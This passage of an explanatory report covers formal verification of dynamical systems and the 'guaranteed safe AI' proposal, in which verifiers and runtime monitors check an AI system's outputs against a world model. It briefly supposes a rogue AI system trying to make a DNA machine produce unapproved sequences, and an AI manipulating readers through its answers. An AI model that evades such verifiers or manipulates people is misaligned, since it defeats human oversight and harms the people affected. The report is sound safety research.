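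s is safe and i meets the assumption ⇒ the next state is safe

s is safe ⇒ the output meets the guarantee

Under the rule for connecting components, the whole system is safe if every component passes its check and the components' guarantees, together with the assumption about outside inputs, imply every component's own assumption. A second rule, for coarse-graining, allows a proof about a coarse model to be carried back to the fine one. In principle, an engineer could prove each part safe in a coarse version, carry the proofs back, and combine them.

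The coarse-graining rule needs a map under which the fine and coarse dynamics match exactly, and earlier sections give few physical examples of such a map. Capucci and Myers also treat a quantitative property, *input-to-state stability*, which bounds a system's distance from rest by the sum of a term that fades over time and a term set by the system's largest input. Each connection between systems reduces the slack in the stability proof, and the joined system is certified only if enough slack remains. They leave practical software for future work.

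The standard test for components in a loop is the *small-gain condition*. The first block has a gain of 1, since x settles within whatever bound holds for y, and the hidden block has a gain of 1/10. Each pass around the loop therefore multiplies the bounds by 1/10. If x stays within 1 of zero, y stays within 0.1, so x eventually settles within about 0.1, y then settles within about 0.01, and so on. Repeating the argument proves that x goes to zero, which can't be proved by using the disturbance model only once.

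The condition is that the gains multiply to less than 1. With d = 0.5, which would mean a heater in the hidden block, the product is 2 and the temperatures really do grow without limit. But the test ignores signs, like the earlier bounds for loops of models, so it can also fail for a stable system. Consider

x′ = −x + y

y′ = −x − 0.5y

The product is again 2, but both variables still go to zero because the cross terms cancel in the rate of change of x² + y², leaving −2x² − y². *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) contrasts small-gain reasoning with *dissipativity*, which treats the connections differently and can use such cancellations.

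Joining approximate models takes more care, since each one receives approximate inputs. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems* (2022) therefore uses a relation that tolerates some mismatch in the inputs, and *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (2026) does the same for systems with randomness.

Models can also form a series, such as models of atoms, grains and a beam. *Control Systems with Model Hierarchies* (2026) links distant models through chains of simulation functions, because a direct function may exist only between models with similar detail. The error bounds add up along the chain. If each of five links is accurate to within 0.03, the first and last models are guaranteed to agree only to within 0.15.

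### How large a system these methods can handle

The largest proofs are about linear systems. Most of them work by computing a set that contains every state the system can reach, then checking that this set does not overlap the unsafe set. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of a yearly comparison of tools that do this.

| System | Variables | Time | Reported by |
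|---|---|---|---|
| Heat spreading through a block | 125,000 | 1,193 s | Althoff and colleagues |
| Randomly generated system | 5,000 | 27 s | Althoff and colleagues |
| Beam under a varying load | 2,000 | 68 s | Althoff and colleagues |
| Electrical circuit | 578 | 2.6 s | Bjørn and colleagues |
| Part of the International Space Station | 270 | 0.3 s | Bjørn and colleagues |

Bjørn and colleagues' method is fast because it takes long time steps while the system is far from danger and shortens them only when the proof would otherwise fail. For a heat problem with 200 variables, it needed 28 steps, compared with 20,000 for a fixed-step method. The result can't be reused if the safety property changes.

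The heat problem is unusually easy, even though its 125,000 variables sound close to what a real engineering model needs. One corner of the block starts hot and the rest starts cold, and the only uncertainty is the hot corner's starting temperature, a single number between 0.9 and 1.1. The property concerns only the temperature at the centre of the block. Because the system is linear, the program only has to work out how that temperature depends on the starting values. The random systems are also easy, because they all damp disturbances strongly. Neither tool had a result for the heat problem with a million variables.

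The proof also applies only to the mesh. The benchmark requires the peak temperature at the centre to within about 0.0001. The peak is 0.0116 with 125,000 mesh points and 0.0101 with a million, a difference of about 15 times the required precision. To draw conclusions about the block itself, the engineer would also need a proven bound on the mesh error.

Nonlinear systems are far harder. The competition's report on them, also titled *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026), covers six tools and seven problems. *Verse* (2026) uses several of the standard problems, including a pair of coupled oscillators, a predator-prey model and a seven-variable model of enzyme activity. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) tests a pendulum, a cruise control and a simple car, all controlled by neural networks.

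Uncertainty compounds from step to step. At each step, a typical tool replaces the nonlinear law with a linear one plus an error band, which grows roughly with the square of the enclosure's width. A wider enclosure therefore needs a wider band, which widens the enclosure further. *RAZeR* (2026) reports that some established methods fail on its benchmarks because of this growth, which it calls "set explosion". Its own method for simplifying the enclosures gives tighter results on almost all of the eleven scenarios, but looser results on two.

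### Why fluids, molecules and organisms are out of reach

Size is the most obvious obstacle, since a simulation that resolves every eddy can need tens of trillions of grid points and its equations are nonlinear. Instability would remain a problem even with unlimited computing power, because no coarse model that predicts a single future can stay close to every outcome of a chaotic flow. Girard and Pappas handled instability by keeping all six unstable directions in the coarse model, but a turbulent flow has far too many to keep. The alternative is a coarse model with a disturbance wide enough to cover every outcome. That can work for a property that holds along all trajectories, such as a bound on total energy, but it won't help much in predicting where a wing stalls.

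Molecules raise a different difficulty, because the laws that describe them in bulk hold only on average. If a box contains 100 gas molecules, the chance of finding all of them in the left half is about 10⁻³⁰, but the laws of motion permit it. A strictly sound abstraction must also permit it, along with every other unlikely arrangement, and a model that permits all of these proves very little. The stochastic version can instead give such events a tiny probability. This requires a proven limit on how fast V rises on average, and the limit must hold from every permitted state.

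Nobody has such a limit for the closures in common use. To make an eddy-viscosity model sound, someone would have to bound the closure's error in the Reynolds stresses, as we did for z, for every flow the model might be used on. That bound would be wide wherever the flow separates. Cloud schemes also lack such a limit, as do learned closures, whose developers measure their accuracy on samples.

With organisms, it often isn't clear what the coarse model should cover. The heart twins, for example, use the ion currents of a typical healthy cell, not the patient's. Even if a tissue model were proved to cover that cell model, the patient's own cells might still behave in ways that neither model permits.

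## Whether a safety-grade world model can be assembled from parts

Some AI safety researchers want to use proofs like these to control what a powerful AI system can do. In the approach that Dalrymple and colleagues call *guaranteed safe AI*, the AI system proposes an output, such as a plan or a control signal. A program called a *verifier* then uses the world model to check whether the output's effects would meet the safety specification, and only approved outputs take effect. The guarantee can be a full proof or a proven upper limit on the probability of harm. It concerns only the outputs, so nobody needs to understand how the AI system works inside, but it depends heavily on the world model.

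### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | none, with assumptions about the world left implicit in the training data and the AI system's design |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | a learned system that generates causal models with probabilities, which people test against models from the scientific literature |
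| 3 | causal models with probabilities that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | models proved to be sound abstractions of the basic laws of physics |
| 5 | none, because the specification holds in every possible world |

By this ranking, a learned weather model is at level 1. A conventional climate model is closer to level 3 because people wrote its equations, but the bugs that went unnoticed in ICON and IFS-FESOM suggest that nobody had fully audited either. No model described so far is at level 4. Even the proof about heat in a block, with its 125,000 variables, started from equations on a mesh rather than the basic laws of physics.

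For level 4, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that today's best physical theories are completely accurate in certain domains. A proof could rest on those theories if the specification also required the AI system to stay within those domains. They expect this to take an immense amount of computation, which they suggest reducing by using approximate models as parts of one another, much as science treats fluids as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed this in 2023.

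In principle, if a model of grains covers every behaviour of the atoms, and a model of the beam covers every behaviour of the grains, then the beam model covers the atoms too. But scientists haven't linked their models this way. They fit force fields to quantum calculations and take turbulence constants from experiments, usually without a proven limit on the error. The success of science shows that nested models are useful, but not that anyone can prove that the links between them are sound. A more realistic plan is to start at the lowest level whose laws people are willing to assume, such as the circuit laws for a power line, and accept something closer to level 3.

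### What the parts have to support

*Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), funds work on the tools this would need. Its 2024 call for theory proposals, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, listed three ways models should combine and three relations between models that users should be able to prove. Most of these have appeared in earlier sections under other names.

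| What the call asked for | Example |
|---|---|
| Combining: switching between modes, with specified transitions | a power line that is in or out of service |
| Combining: systems side by side that must agree at an interface | atoms at a crack tip, finite elements around them |
| Combining: one system's behaviour sets another's parameters | an atomic model that supplies the stiffness of a beam |
| Relation: exact simulation, including bisimulation | the row of black and white cells, grouped into pairs |
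| Relation: sound abstraction | the hidden metal block, replaced with a disturbance |
| Relation: approximation within a bounded distance | the memoryless equation for the blocks, accurate to within 0.03 |

The closures in common use for turbulence and clouds meet none of the three relations.

The call also asked for models that combine probability with *nondeterminism*, which means listing possibilities without saying how likely each one is. For example, a model might give a valve's probability of failure only as a range from 1% to 3%, and the proof must hold for every value in that range. Suppose a leak requires two such valves to fail. The probability of a leak is at most 0.09% if the failures are independent, but it could be as high as 3% if they might share a cause.

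In its most ambitious form, the framework ARIA wanted would contain a single composite model of every process that matters for protecting humanity from catastrophe.

### Which levels a model needs

A world model doesn't have to describe everything. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the right level of detail depends on the safety specification and on where the AI system will operate. Three cases show how much the modelling task varies as a result.

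| Case | Levels needed | What a wide bound could cover | No usable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid controller | power lines, generators, control software | demand, weather, the sudden loss of a power station | attackers and operators' mistakes |
| Screen for DNA orders | anything from a list of sequences to the whole human body | whether a virus can enter a human cell, if someone could prove the bound | what an unfamiliar sequence does in the body |
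| General assistant | readers' beliefs and actions, and other people's responses | how much information an answer carries | how an answer changes what people do |

### A grid controller

Suppose an AI system controls the power stations on a 50-hertz grid, and the specification says that the frequency must stay above 49.5 hertz. If a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down as their spinning parts give up energy to fill the gap. At first,

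rate of fall = 50 × missing power / (2 × stored energy)

With 120 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy and one gigawatt missing, the frequency falls by about 0.21 hertz per second and reaches the limit in about 2.4 seconds. If the loss is never larger and the stored energy never smaller, the controller always has about that long to respond, whatever caused the failure. The model doesn't need the atoms in the turbine, or even the reason it stopped. (This treats the grid as one big machine. A real proof would also have to cover differences between regions.)

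The difficult part is deciding which failures the model should allow. A grid with 1,000 lines has 1,000 ways to lose one line, 499,500 ways to lose two and about 166 million ways to lose three. A model in which every line may fail at once is sound, but it can't be used to prove that the power stays on. A useful proof therefore has to assume a limit on simultaneous failures, which a cyberattack could exceed. The model also has to match the actual grid, and MISO's model didn't in 2003.

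Even so, Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names electrical grids as a good fit, because the approach works best where the science is solid and chaos doesn't dominate. Ammann co-authored the framework and now directs ARIA's programme.

### A screen for DNA orders

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI system that screens DNA orders. It would reject sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen or toxin and accept useful ones. The world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease.

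Taken broadly, that is a model of the whole human body. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, argues that predicting how a virus affects people would require simulating a body down to its molecules. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says proving DNA safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Ammann replies with a narrower question, which is whether a given virus can get into a human cell. A program would pair each protein that the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus in. With 10 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins, that makes 30,000 pairs. Each calculation covers a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus in, it can't infect anyone, regardless of what else biologists don't know about it. Because the bound is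 wide, the screen would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

This is a much better question, but nobody can yet prove the answer. Computed energy barriers vary widely even for one well-studied enzyme, and learned force fields have no proven error limit. Some viruses also use several proteins together to enter a cell, so checking one pair at a time may not be sound. Ammann acknowledges that the full scheme, which adds a store of matching antibodies, is beyond current capabilities.

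*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models of physical systems, which people can often check by analysis or simulation, from models of partly understood mechanisms, which usually need experiments. The grid mostly belongs to the first group and viral entry to the second.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro avoids the biology by describing a machine that makes only sequences on an approved list, which a biosafety board might draw up. The proof has to show that nobody, including a rogue AI system, can get the machine to make anything else. That takes models of software, electronics and physical tampering, all of which concern things people designed. The board still has to judge every sequence before researchers can make it.

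### A general assistant

A natural specification for an assistant that answers questions from anyone is that its advice never leads to harm. The world model would then have to include what people who read the advice believe and what they do next. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest using a nondeterministic model instead, which gives a set of things a person might do, and having the verifier check all of them.

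It is hard to choose which reader behaviours the set should include. If it includes every possible action, some reader might burn down a house after getting a bread recipe, or after getting no answer, so no output could pass the check. The specification could instead limit how much an answer raises the probability of harm compared with giving no answer. But checking that limit requires the missing model of how answers change behaviour.

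Ammann agrees that chatbots are a poor fit, and suggests limiting how much information AI systems that solve formal problems can pass on. If a solution is provably correct and provably the only one, the AI system can only give it or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit. If there are 1,024 acceptable solutions, its choice can convey 10 bits. By comparison, a 200-word reply in ordinary conversation carries about 1,000 bits, based on a common estimate of roughly one bit per letter of English, and nobody knows how many bits it takes to manipulate a person.

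Narrow guarantees are still possible for an assistant that also takes actions. For example, a verifier could ensure that the assistant never orders a payment above a set amount, because this guarantee requires only a model of the payment software.

### Confidence over many steps

Even a careful world model may be wrong, so Dalrymple and colleagues give a rule for how much confidence a proof leaves. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

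(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1 in 10,000, confidence falls to 37% after 10,000 steps. Keeping it at 99% over the same number of steps requires an ε of about 1 in a million. A grid controller that acts once a second takes 10,000 steps in less than three hours. Keeping its confidence at 99% over a year would require an ε of about 1 in 3 billion.

The rule assumes that ε is the chance of an error at each step *given that the model has been right so far*. If we know only the overall chance of an error at each step, and not how the errors are related, the guaranteed confidence is 1 − nε, which is zero in the first example. At the other extreme, if the model is either right at every step or wrong at every step, the confidence is 99.99%. We can't determine which case we are in by testing the steps separately.

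Evidence for such a small ε is also hard to collect. To be 95% confident that ε is below 1 in a million, an engineer needs about 3 million independent steps without an error, under real-use conditions.

A *runtime monitor* can ease the requirement. It compares what happens with what the world model allows, and switches control to a simpler backup when the two differ. If it catches 99% of model errors in time, an ε of 1 in 10,000 falls to 1 in a million, and the 37% rises to 99%. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest running the AI system for a limited time and then requiring a new proof. This makes each proof easier, but the risks still compound over successive periods.

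Ammann describes a design in which the proof covers just the next few steps and has to show only that the backup could still recover. This suits a power grid, where operators can disconnect some customers to rebalance supply and demand. It doesn't help with DNA that has already reached a customer, or with advice that someone has already followed.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The second claim seems wrong, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and monitoring tests whether it is.

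### Whether the problem has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds makes a stronger objection, that the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent that time analysing threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Writing the assumptions down is useful, but they may still be false.

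Omohundro's more substantial reply is that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify whatever happens to exist. Chip designers, for instance, follow rules that give strong guarantees about how a chip will behave. This works for a grid's control system and for a DNA machine with an approved list, but not for human cells or human readers, because nobody designed them.

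Dickson also objects that a proof about the physical world would need detailed and complete data about its starting state. Ammann answers that the model has to be correct but not exact. We can guarantee that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. The two metal blocks support this, since we could bound both temperatures from rough starting ranges alone.

Ammann's example is less convincing. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The springs are a useful coarse model, and the robot plays well enough to beat most people. But, as Ammann notes, the springs have no certified error bound, so nobody has shown that the model is sound.

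Another objection is that chaos makes any sufficiently accurate model impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and a bound can indeed hold even when the exact path is unpredictable. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This second argument is weak because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every permitted situation.

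### ARIA's change of course

Dickson points out that engineers proved the Perseverance Mars lander's software free of certain faults, but proved nothing about the landing. ARIA's programme has now also turned to software.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a November interview with David Dalrymple, explains why ARIA dropped a planned phase of machine-learning research. Frontier AI had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, and general AI systems would probably soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

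The programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, reports that £18 million moved from machine learning to the mathematical tools. It adds that the programme also made this change because timely international agreement to put powerful AI systems behind verified gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme therefore now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where an earlier US programme had shown that verified software could withstand sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter. Energy, transport and other physical systems come later, as the tools mature.

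ARIA doesn't say that physical world models failed. But the programme is due to end in late 2027, so it may not produce much evidence about them.

One of its theory projects, led by Fernando Rosas at the University of Sussex, does concern abstractions at several scales. *AI in a vat* (2025), which the programme helped to fund, studies how far a world model used to test AI agents can be simplified, and finds a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025), which Rosas co-wrote, shows how to split a large world model into smaller interacting ones. Both papers start with a whole model and simplify it or take it apart. Someone who wants to model a cell or a steel beam has the opposite problem of building a whole model from existing models of the parts.

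For scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistency check can show that two models use the same units and agree about how much water passes between them. Such a check could have saved the Mars Climate Orbiter. But the University of York notes that engineers often use different models and assumptions for design, testing and monitoring, and that keeping them consistent gets harder as AI systems become more adaptive.

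But models can be consistent and still share a mistake. For example, three of the hydrological models for French rivers leave out the effect of carbon dioxide on plants.
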